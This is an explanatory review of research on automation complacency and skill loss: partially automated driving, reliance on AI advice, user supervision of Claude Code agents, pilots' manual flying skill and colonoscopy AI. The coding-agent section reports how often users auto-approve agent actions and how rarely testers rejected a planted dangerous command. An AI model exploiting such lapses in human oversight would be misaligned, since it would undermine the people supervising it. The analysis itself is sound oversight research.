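*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared partly automated driving with driving by hand. The studies had 1,482 participants. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. The differences in the table are in standardised units, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

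| What changed with the automation on | Average difference | 95% interval | Road and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher | No reliable difference |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more | No reliable difference |
| Side activities, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more | 0.76 more in simulators, 0.11 more on the road |

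The gaze result is the most dependable, because Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had left out studies with small effects. They did find signs of this for side activities. Three simulator samples produced most of the increase in side activities, and the road studies alone showed no significant increase.

The road studies may have missed a real increase, however. Of the eight studies of side activities that Vasta and Biondi discuss, only two let people drive much as they normally would. In the other six, researchers either restricted drivers' phone use or watched them drive, which would discourage most people from texting.

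Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away because supervising the car is boring and they want something else to do. That would explain the change in gaze without overtrust, but their data support it only weakly. Drivers reported less workload with the automation on in studies that gave them a second task in both modes, but not in studies without one. Bored drivers may fill the spare time with other activities, which would keep their workload from falling. Showing this would require measuring workload before drivers start those activities.

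The length of each look away from the road can also matter more than the total time spent looking away, because a driver's chance of catching a sudden hazard depends on the gaps between looks. The same is true of pilots checking cockpit instruments. Gaspar and Carney followed ten drivers for five days in 2019. On average, the drivers spent no more time looking away with the automation on, but their longest periods of looking away came in that mode.

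### A month with the same car

Two studies in the meta-analysis compared experienced users of partial automation with new ones. In both, only the experienced users engaged more in other activities when the automation was on. Experienced users might differ from new ones in other ways, so a better test follows the same drivers as they get used to a car.

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo saloons to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks. Cameras recorded how often they used a phone, ate, groomed themselves or operated the car's controls and screen. The cars received two software updates during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time the drivers spent on these activities.

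| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Automated, weeks 1–2 | Automated, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B behaved as the warning predicts. At first they were more careful when using the automation than when driving by hand, but after two weeks they had more than tripled their side activities. Group A also took both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its automated driving time in the second fortnight, up from 0.5%.

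But these two groups hardly used the automation. Group B's figure of 24.7% represents around nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities in about 36 minutes of driving. Group A's rise in total side activity was not statistically significant. Its final level was also close to its level when driving by hand, so a critic could say that these drivers were unusually cautious with an unfamiliar system at first and then returned to normal.

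*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which ran the project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a simpler account, reporting that all three groups spent more of their time on side activities with the automation than without it. That is true of the second fortnight. But over the whole month, weighting each percentage by the hours driven, side activities took up about 11% of group A's time with the automation and 14% of its time without it, and about 11% and 12% for group B.

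Group C's behaviour is harder to explain away. These drivers used the automation for about 26 hours and spent roughly a third of that time doing something else, about twice as much as when they drove by hand. They did this from the start rather than drifting into it over the month. One reason may be their training. Groups A and B had heard about the system's limits, while group C heard mainly about its benefits and watched a researcher use it. In the simulator experiment that raised or lowered drivers' trust with introductory information, a favourable introduction also led people to look away more. Reagan and colleagues can't separate the effect of training from that of the software updates or group C's longer commutes.

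Side activity is also an imperfect measure of looking away. Group C's total includes time spent just holding a phone, which took up 9% of all its driving. And drivers chose when to turn the automation on. If they chose quiet stretches of motorway, they may have eaten or done other things because the road was quiet, and might have done the same while driving manually.

In the second study that the IIHS release describes, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Autopilot monitored their attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no movement for a while, a reminder appeared, and the driver could dismiss it by nudging the wheel. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, roughly one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, first reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to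 a stronger warning fell by 64%.

They had learned how long they could ignore the car. As the month went on, they also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder. This is good evidence that people adjust their behaviour to consequences, as Moray and Inagaki would expect, but these drivers had learned to avoid the alarm, and a driver who times the nudges perfectly can still miss a lorry stopped in the lane. The numbers overstate the problem in one respect, since drivers had at least one hand on the wheel in about half of the warnings. One driver also accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out of the system.

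### How much looking away is too much?

None of these figures shows that drivers look away too much. A car that steers itself won't drift out of its lane while the driver glances at a screen, so the best amount of time to spend watching the road may be lower than in a car without automation. In its guidelines, the US road safety agency classes a task as distracting if it takes the driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total, but Vasta and Biondi point out that it wrote these limits for manual driving.

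A limit for partial automation would have to be based on the hazards the car can't handle. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 58 metres in two seconds. Whether that matters depends on how often something the system fails to detect appears in that distance, and on how soon the driver would have to react. As with the nurse's pump, the limit should also take into account harm to other people.

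Crash records should show whether drivers have got the balance wrong, but the comparison has to account for the type of road. Suppose there are four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on motorways, whether or not the car is driving itself. If nine tenths of automated miles but only a third of manual miles are on motorways, there will be 1.3 crashes per million automated miles and 3.0 per million manual miles. Automation would appear to prevent more than half of all crashes even though it had prevented none.

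Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, compared crash rates for certain Nissan and BMW models, looking at the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that partial automation should prevent. She tested whether it reduced these crashes beyond what automatic braking and lane-departure systems already achieved. IIHS (2024) reported no additional benefit in these cars, and its president compared partial automation to convenience features such as heated seats.

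This result doesn't settle much about monitoring. The records don't show whether the automation was on when a crash happened. Suppose it is on for a tenth of drivers' exposure to such crashes and makes crashes 30% more likely during that time. The total would then rise by only 3%, which would be very hard to detect. The automation might also have prevented some crashes by steering steadily and caused others by making drivers less attentive. Critics of the warning can fairly say that looking away has not produced an obvious rise in crashes in these cars. Its defenders can reply that crashes should have fallen if the machine drives well and the drivers are still alert.

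### Checking an AI's answer

Unlike a driver, someone using an AI assistant can check an answer for as long as they like or accept it at once, because it stays on the screen. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. Many researchers had blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust when people accepted wrong answers.

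Earlier researchers had been puzzled that people accepted an AI's wrong advice just as often when it came with an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this was because checking many explanations took as much work as solving the problem. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In a hard maze, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation let them check the suggested exit quickly. In an easy maze, explanations made little difference because participants could find the exit themselves. Explanations that were harder to check helped less, and participants also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer paid more.

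These results support the critics, since people who trust a machine blindly would be expected to ignore how much effort checking takes. The studies also come closer than the spacecraft experiments to a test that Moray could accept, because the researchers varied both the effort and the rewards. But they don't show whether people adjusted their checking enough, only that they adjusted it in the right direction. Someone who should check eight answers in ten might go from checking two to checking four when checking gets easier. Experiments in which people solve mazes for small payments also leave out anyone harmed by a wrong answer that someone else chose to accept.

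*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Ziyang Guo and colleagues, 2024) later provided the missing standard for a different part of the problem. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and the same goal. It then divides people's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

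For example, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 40 patients, and the AI is right about 25 of them and the doctor about 15. If the evidence is good enough to tell who is right in each case, an ideal doctor would follow the AI 25 times and get all 40 right. The real doctor follows it 30 times. At least five of those 30 decisions must be wrong, so she can get at most 35 right and loses five to overreliance. If she gets only 27 right, she loses another eight because she can't reliably tell good advice from bad. Telling her to trust the AI less would, at best, fix the smaller loss.

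Someone counting the wrong answers accepted would have attributed both losses to overreliance. But this calculation takes the doctor's evidence as given, so it doesn't show whether she should have spent another ten minutes looking for more, which is what Vasconcelos and colleagues asked.

### Supervising coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on its own in a series of steps. Anthropic, an American AI company, makes one called Claude Code. In early 2026, by default it asked the user to approve each action. Users could turn on automatic approval instead, and they could interrupt the agent while it was working.

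Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Taken alone, this looks like growing complacency. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and half of them last less than about 45 seconds.)

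Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. A new user inspects each step before it happens, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. That would be close to what Moray recommended. Approving hundreds of harmless steps takes a lot of effort, and in programming people can often test the result or undo a mistake afterwards. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for software developers were irreversible.

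The two percentages don't establish this, though, partly because interruptions can rise while oversight falls. A user who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, because he can reject an action he dislikes when the agent asks. Suppose that in 100 turns a new user rejects 12 actions and interrupts five times, while an experienced user rejects four and interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts more but steps in 13 times in total, compared with 17 for the new user.

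Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other interruptions, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some newcomers may have approved each step only because that was the default.

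People with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach that number by the following February. Users for whom the agent had failed badly may have stopped using it long before then, which would leave a less cautious group.

Usage logs also don't record the interruptions that should have happened but didn't, so they can't show whether users check at a sensible rate. Another of Anthropic's results fits the critics' view less well. Some human involvement was present in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are presumably more likely. Approving each step of a long task also takes more effort, so less involvement on complex tasks could still be the best policy, but nobody has shown that it is.

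### When the prompt is in plain view

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the same kind of user much less favorably. People approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which the company took as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone doesn't show that, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work. This is consistent with people saving their attention for the decisions that matter, but plans may also give them more to disagree with.

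The company then tested directly whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

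This is the best evidence from the use of AI agents for the warning about overtrust. The command was on the screen and the tester had to respond to it, so the position of the display can't explain why testers approved it. Most did so even early in the session, so fatigue or a long run of harmless requests can't be the main reason. Such a run wouldn't justify much trust anyway. By the rule of thumb for machines that have never failed, someone who has seen 50 harmless requests still can't rule out that one in 17 is dangerous.

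But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone who thinks the computer is a disposable test machine may read a command that would wipe it and approve it anyway. The 13.6% is also a share of dangerous commands only, so it has the same limits as the 33% from the gauge experiment. Suppose that reading a request takes five seconds and that approving a dangerous one leads to ten hours of repairs. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, reading each request saves an average of 3.6 seconds, which is less time than it takes. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, it saves 36 seconds and is clearly worthwhile. The calculation also changes if the command exposes customers' data, because most of the harm then falls on the customers.

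Anthropic was studying its own product both times, and it had a position to argue for. In February it advised against rules that would make people approve every action, and in August it was replacing such approvals with an automated check by default. It described users as monitoring actively in February and as clicking by reflex in August, but both descriptions support letting the agent do more without asking. Both could be true, since a programmer may skim the requests and still notice when the work goes wrong. But Claude itself did much of the classifying in the February study, and outsiders can't examine the private sessions behind either set of figures.

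An independent team could get better evidence by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the real work of users who had agreed to it. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors. The team could vary how rare the imitations were and record whether users rejected them when asked for approval, interrupted them later or never noticed. If users who auto-approve every action caught as many imitations as those who approve each step, it would be hard to call the auto-approvers complacent.

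## Whether pilots lose their flying skill

A pilot who notices at once that the autopilot has failed still has to fly the aircraft. Bainbridge, writing about plant operators, warned that people who have spent years supervising a machine will lose skill and do badly when they have to take over from it. Airline pilots are a good group to test this warning on because they learned to fly by hand before they learned to manage a computer, and simulators can record how well they still fly by hand.

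The argument for the warning is that skills fade when people don't use them, and cockpit automation removes most of the occasions to use them. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management computer stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. Even pilots who take the controls usually have a flight director, a display that shows them which way to steer.

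Most pilots seem to believe that automation erodes their flying skill. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) asked 66 pilots at one airline whether flying an automated aircraft had affected their manual flying, and 77% said it had got worse. For a long time there was little evidence beyond pilots' opinions. In 2007 Owen and Funk found 31 items of evidence for the claim, but nearly all of them were pilots' opinions, and most of those came from two studies.

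### What happens to a skill without practice

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on people who had learned something and then stopped doing it. The average loss of skill grew from almost nothing straight after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss that large would take someone from the middle of a newly trained group to below about 92% of it. People lost less skill at physical tasks than at mental ones, and less at tasks that depend on speed than at tasks that depend on accuracy.

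Tatel and Ackerman, in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), reviewed far more evidence (457 reports), but only on procedural skills with a physical component. They estimated that with each month without practice, people's scores fall by 0.08 standard deviations on tests of accuracy and 0.06 on tests of speed. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

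These rates are averages over very different tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of training relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break. The monthly rates are therefore a reason to schedule refresher training, but an airline can't use them to predict when each pilot will need it.

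People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus found that relearning lists of nonsense syllables after a month took him about a fifth less time than learning them had. His result doesn't show how many approaches a rusty pilot needs. Relearning also makes decay harder to measure. If a researcher averages someone's first ten attempts after a six-month break, the loss looks smaller than it was, because the later attempts benefit from the earlier ones. Tatel and Ackerman therefore recommend separating retention from relearning. The first attempt matters most for a pilot in an emergency, who may not get another.

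Most people in this research had stopped using the skill altogether, whereas an airline pilot still lands by hand a few times a month and usually has thousands of hours of practice. In a 1971 study closer to the question, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and work the controls had faded surprisingly little, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and do mental calculations had deteriorated significantly.

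### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split among working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, volunteered for about five hours in a NASA simulator. They flew some routes with the autopilot on, some by hand with the flight director, and some by hand from the basic instruments alone ("raw data"). Only two of them ever practised flying on raw data in their normal work.

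Their hand-flying held up well. On the arrival, pilots flying on raw data strayed by more than 10 knots from seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four of 48 on autopilot. They missed the most, 11 of 48, when they flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle still on. None of these differences was statistically significant. Casner and colleagues suspected that the 11 misses came from a problem with the autothrottle or with the pilots' understanding of it. Either would be a different fault from forgetting how to fly. The pilots had more trouble flying by hand when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, a busy manoeuvre in which they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds.

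The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and its map, so the pilots had to find their way by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned early in their training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty. But four failed to start a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told the news service Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

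The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
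| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed each failure, but many followed the faulty instrument anyway. During the airspeed failure, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

These results are good evidence that experienced pilots navigate poorly without the computer, but weaker evidence that they have forgotten how. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so nobody knows how well the same 16 people would have done 20 years earlier. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigate by radio beacon every day. The copilot was working for the researchers and had instructions not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions. A real copilot would have caught some of the errors, so a normal crew would probably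 have done better.

The experiment also suggests that poor monitoring may cause skill loss, which would connect the two warnings about automation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer was navigating, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they let their minds wander.

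But with 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. It may also have a simpler explanation than skill loss: a pilot who daydreams in the simulator may miss a turn because he isn't paying attention.

### Recent practice and precise flying

Ebbatson gave his 66 pilots a harder test of hand-flying. Just after a licence check in a Boeing 737 simulator, they flew an approach on raw data with one engine out and a crosswind. They followed the instrument landing system's radio beams, which mark the line of the runway and the correct descent path, and then had to abandon the landing because of low cloud.

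An examiner judged that 78% of the pilots flew to the standard their airline wanted. The other 22% were rated "tolerable", meaning they were not necessarily endangering the aircraft but were no example to others. The thesis's abstract uses the harsher word "poor" for their performance. None of them had failed the licence check beforehand, though that was a different test. The scale's lowest grades meant "tolerable", so the examiner could not have marked anyone as unsafe.

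Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier speed on the test approach, with a correlation of −0.44 between recent practice and variation in speed. Total career flying hours made no difference. Pilots with long experience on older, less automated aircraft used the controls more smoothly in parts of the test, but did not fly more accurately. Ebbatson concluded that a strong foundation of manual flying may not protect pilots who have not practised lately.

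Some of this may be chance. Ebbatson tested 74 measures of performance and found 12 related to recent practice, when chance alone would produce about four. Only two of the 12 concerned the aircraft's altitude or speed, and the rest how much the pilot moved the controls. Skill may also lead to practice, because a pilot who flies well by hand has less to fear from switching off the autopilot and so may do it more often.

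Ebbatson suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, nearly all of whom an airline had picked at random. After a scripted autopilot failure, each pilot flew an approach on raw data. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed further from the radio beams that guide a landing than a licence test allows. The captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large as the first officers'.

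The captains had made about three landings in the previous month and the first officers about 17. But the captains were 20 years older, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. The captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. Any of these differences might explain the gap.

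A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), separated some of them by testing 126 randomly selected pilots from both ranks in both fleets. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the four groups in detail.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16 |
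| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 17 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 4 |

The short-haul captains were older and longer out of flight school than the long-haul first officers, but they landed far more often. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how accurately pilots flew, and the long-haul pilots were less accurate. If age or time since training were the main cause of imprecise flying, rank should have been the strongest predictor. This result is the best evidence that recent practice matters, although the 126 pilots probably include many of the original 57, so the two studies aren't independent.

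The study still has two problems. All the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340 and all the short-haul pilots flew the smaller A320, so the aircraft itself may account for part of the difference. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The more serious problem for the warning about automation is that the study shows the effect of having little practice, and automation is only one reason pilots get little practice. Both aircraft are highly automated, and long-haul pilots land less often because their flights are long and they share the landings, which would be true even without autopilots.

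A 1995 experiment by Veillette comes closer to testing automation. He compared pilots who flew an older version of a jet with pilots who flew a more automated version. According to Friedrich (2021), the two groups controlled the aircraft differently, especially in abnormal operations, and other accounts of the study report that the pilots used to automation strayed further from the correct path. But Veillette did not record how much each pilot had recently flown by hand, and pilots of that period had generally spent more of their careers in older cockpits than today's pilots have.

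### Why the results seem to clash

Casner's paper is often cited as showing that pilots keep their hand-flying skills, and work by Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's teams as showing that they lose them. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. In the 747 simulator, Casner's team counted no error whether a pilot's speed varied by two knots or eight, but Ebbatson's measure would rate the second pilot as much less steady. On the approach, Casner's team counted a deviation only when the needle reached the edge of its scale, while Haslbeck's team used the licence limit, which was roughly half as wide.

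The conditions differed too. Ebbatson's pilots had a dead engine and Haslbeck's had gusts and low cloud, which leave pilots less spare capacity to make up for rustiness. Casner's pilots were volunteers, but Haslbeck's team chose pilots at random because they expected volunteers to be better than average. Casner's conclusion is milder than the usual summary. He and his colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying as rusty, cite Ebbatson's work in support, and recommend at least some extra practice on raw data.

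Physical and mental skill are also hard to separate in a large aircraft, because it responds slowly to the controls. The expert pilots Ebbatson interviewed described predicting what the aircraft would do and acting early. A pilot who predicts badly will fly imprecisely even with good physical skill. The losses in the harder tests of hand-flying might therefore be partly losses of the mental skill that Casner found to be weak.

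Some deviations may even be deliberate, left alone because they are harmless rather than because the pilot is struggling. Haslbeck and colleagues distinguished pilots who keep correcting small errors from those who accept a small, steady error to save effort. On the descent path, 78% of the short-haul results fitted the first pattern, compared with 57% of the long-haul results. This can't excuse much in these experiments, though, because the pilots were told to fly as accurately as possible.

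Following the same pilots for years would give better evidence on skill loss than another comparison between groups. Ebbatson proposed testing pilots repeatedly as they move from manual to highly automated aircraft, but warned that this would be expensive and that some pilots would drop out. Such studies remain scarce. They would also have to account for the regular simulator checks, which give pilots some practice and identify those who need more. Pilots who have never flown an airliner without automation would need a separate study, since some may never have acquired the skills in the first place.

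### Small losses and narrow margins

Critics can accept that flying skill declines and still doubt that it matters, because a statistically significant loss may be too small to endanger anyone. In Ebbatson's test, most pilots flew as well as their airline wished, and in the study of 57 pilots, 48 stayed within licence limits after an unexpected autopilot failure. The limits also leave room for error. In the 747 simulator, the few pilots who strayed off the beams noticed quickly and abandoned the landing, as a careful pilot should.

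Defenders of the warning reply that pilots mostly need these skills in emergencies, when there is less room for error. To see why this matters, suppose in an invented example that the limit is one unit of deviation, and pilots' largest deviations on an ordinary approach follow a bell curve with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Lack of practice adds 0.1 to every pilot's largest deviation, and an emergency adds 0.3.

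| Approaches per 1,000 that break the limit | Well-practised pilots | Rusty pilots | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Emergency | 67 | 159 | 92 |

The same small loss of skill does about 19 times as much damage in an emergency as on a routine flight, so an airline that looked only at its routine flights would see almost nothing wrong. This is a strong argument against judging pilots' skills by routine performance, but it doesn't show how large the loss is or how often such emergencies happen.

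Which skill a pilot needs in the emergency also matters. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed failure in Casner's experiment was similar, and the pilots' repeated stall warnings are the most worrying result in these studies. But automation may not have caused them, since pilots may find this failure confusing whether or not they have lost any skill to automation. In 1974 ice blocked the speed sensors of a Boeing 727 near New York, and the crew, who had no flight management computer, misread the false speeds and stalled.

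More practice is the obvious remedy, but practising with passengers aboard is risky. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in good weather. They struggled to keep the approach stable, let the speed fall too far and struck the runway with the tail. British incident reports contained similar cases, many involving experienced pilots who were due for a simulator check. Some were apparently practising in the aircraft so they would do well in the check.

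Pilots can practise more safely in simulators, but the sessions help only if they train the skills that are fading. In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airlines handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. A pilot who knows which failure is coming practises responding to it, but not working out what has gone wrong.

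## Whether AI tools cost clinicians and programmers their skill

Researchers who test airline pilots seldom know how well those pilots flew before they had automation. But AI tools are new enough in hospitals that researchers can measure doctors' work before and after a tool arrives. The best-known attempt at this concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. As the doctor works, the AI tool draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth.

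Hospitals often judge endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, by their adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer, but the rate also depends on how many of their patients have adenomas.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The centres were in a trial in which the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the roughly three months before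 the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). That ratio would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%, close to the unadjusted 22.4%, so the adjustment hardly changed the result.

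The published counts also allow a comparison of the four centres.

| Centre | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | 3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more normal one. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at the centres that started low, and those fell slightly too.

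Much of the fall came from the five women, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The doctors found at least as many of the growths that matter most after the tool was introduced as before. Advanced adenomas went from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy, and cancers went from six to eight. This is only mildly reassuring, because such growths are rare and the data can't rule out a drop of nearly half in the detection of advanced adenomas.

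### Lost skill or a busier winter?

The trial assigned the tool to particular days, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to work in a centre with or without AI. Other changes that winter could therefore have lowered the detection rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to the workload. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may hurry or tire.

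Budzyń and colleagues list this among their limitations and explain how it happened. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people off their waiting lists. The mix of patients may have changed along with the pace of work. Their median age was 62 before the tool arrived and 59 after, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones.

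Age alone can't explain the result, though. The researchers adjusted only for whether patients were over 60, which captures part of the age difference, but even without any adjustment, three years would account for little. In a later Norwegian study, the odds of finding a growth rose by about 20% for every five years of age, so patients three years younger would have odds about a tenth lower. In Poland, the odds fell by almost a third. The later group also contained more men, who have more adenomas. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

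Critics can make a better argument from the colonoscopies done *with* AI. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is below their unassisted rate a few months earlier. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such tools add about eight percentage points, so if only the doctors' unassisted performance had changed, the assisted rate should have been around 36%. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower both the assisted and unassisted rates. But so would doctors searching less carefully whether or not the tool was on, so the figure doesn't refute the researchers' interpretation. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

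Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that three months could undo 27 years of experience. The doctors had also kept practising without AI, doing 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first.

Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point in answering the objection that the doctors' skills might have drifted for other reasons. They argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. This is reasonable, but it is equally a reason to doubt the "deskilling" in their title. As a mechanism, they propose that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is a change in effort. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI tool was on. Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the team did not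 know whether doctors see less without AI or examine patients differently.

A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor has lost the skill to find it or looked less carefully, but the remedy differs. A hospital could get doctors to look more carefully within days by setting a minimum inspection time, whereas doctors who could no longer recognise a flat growth would need retraining.

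The researchers became more cautious as the debate went on. They told The Hospitalist that the fall in several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025 the journal printed letters from three groups, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and that the field needed better trials to find out whether the effect was real. Romańczyk also told Brumfiel (2025), of the American broadcaster NPR, that he believed the drop was real but that the team could not control many of the variables.

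### Two studies that found no loss

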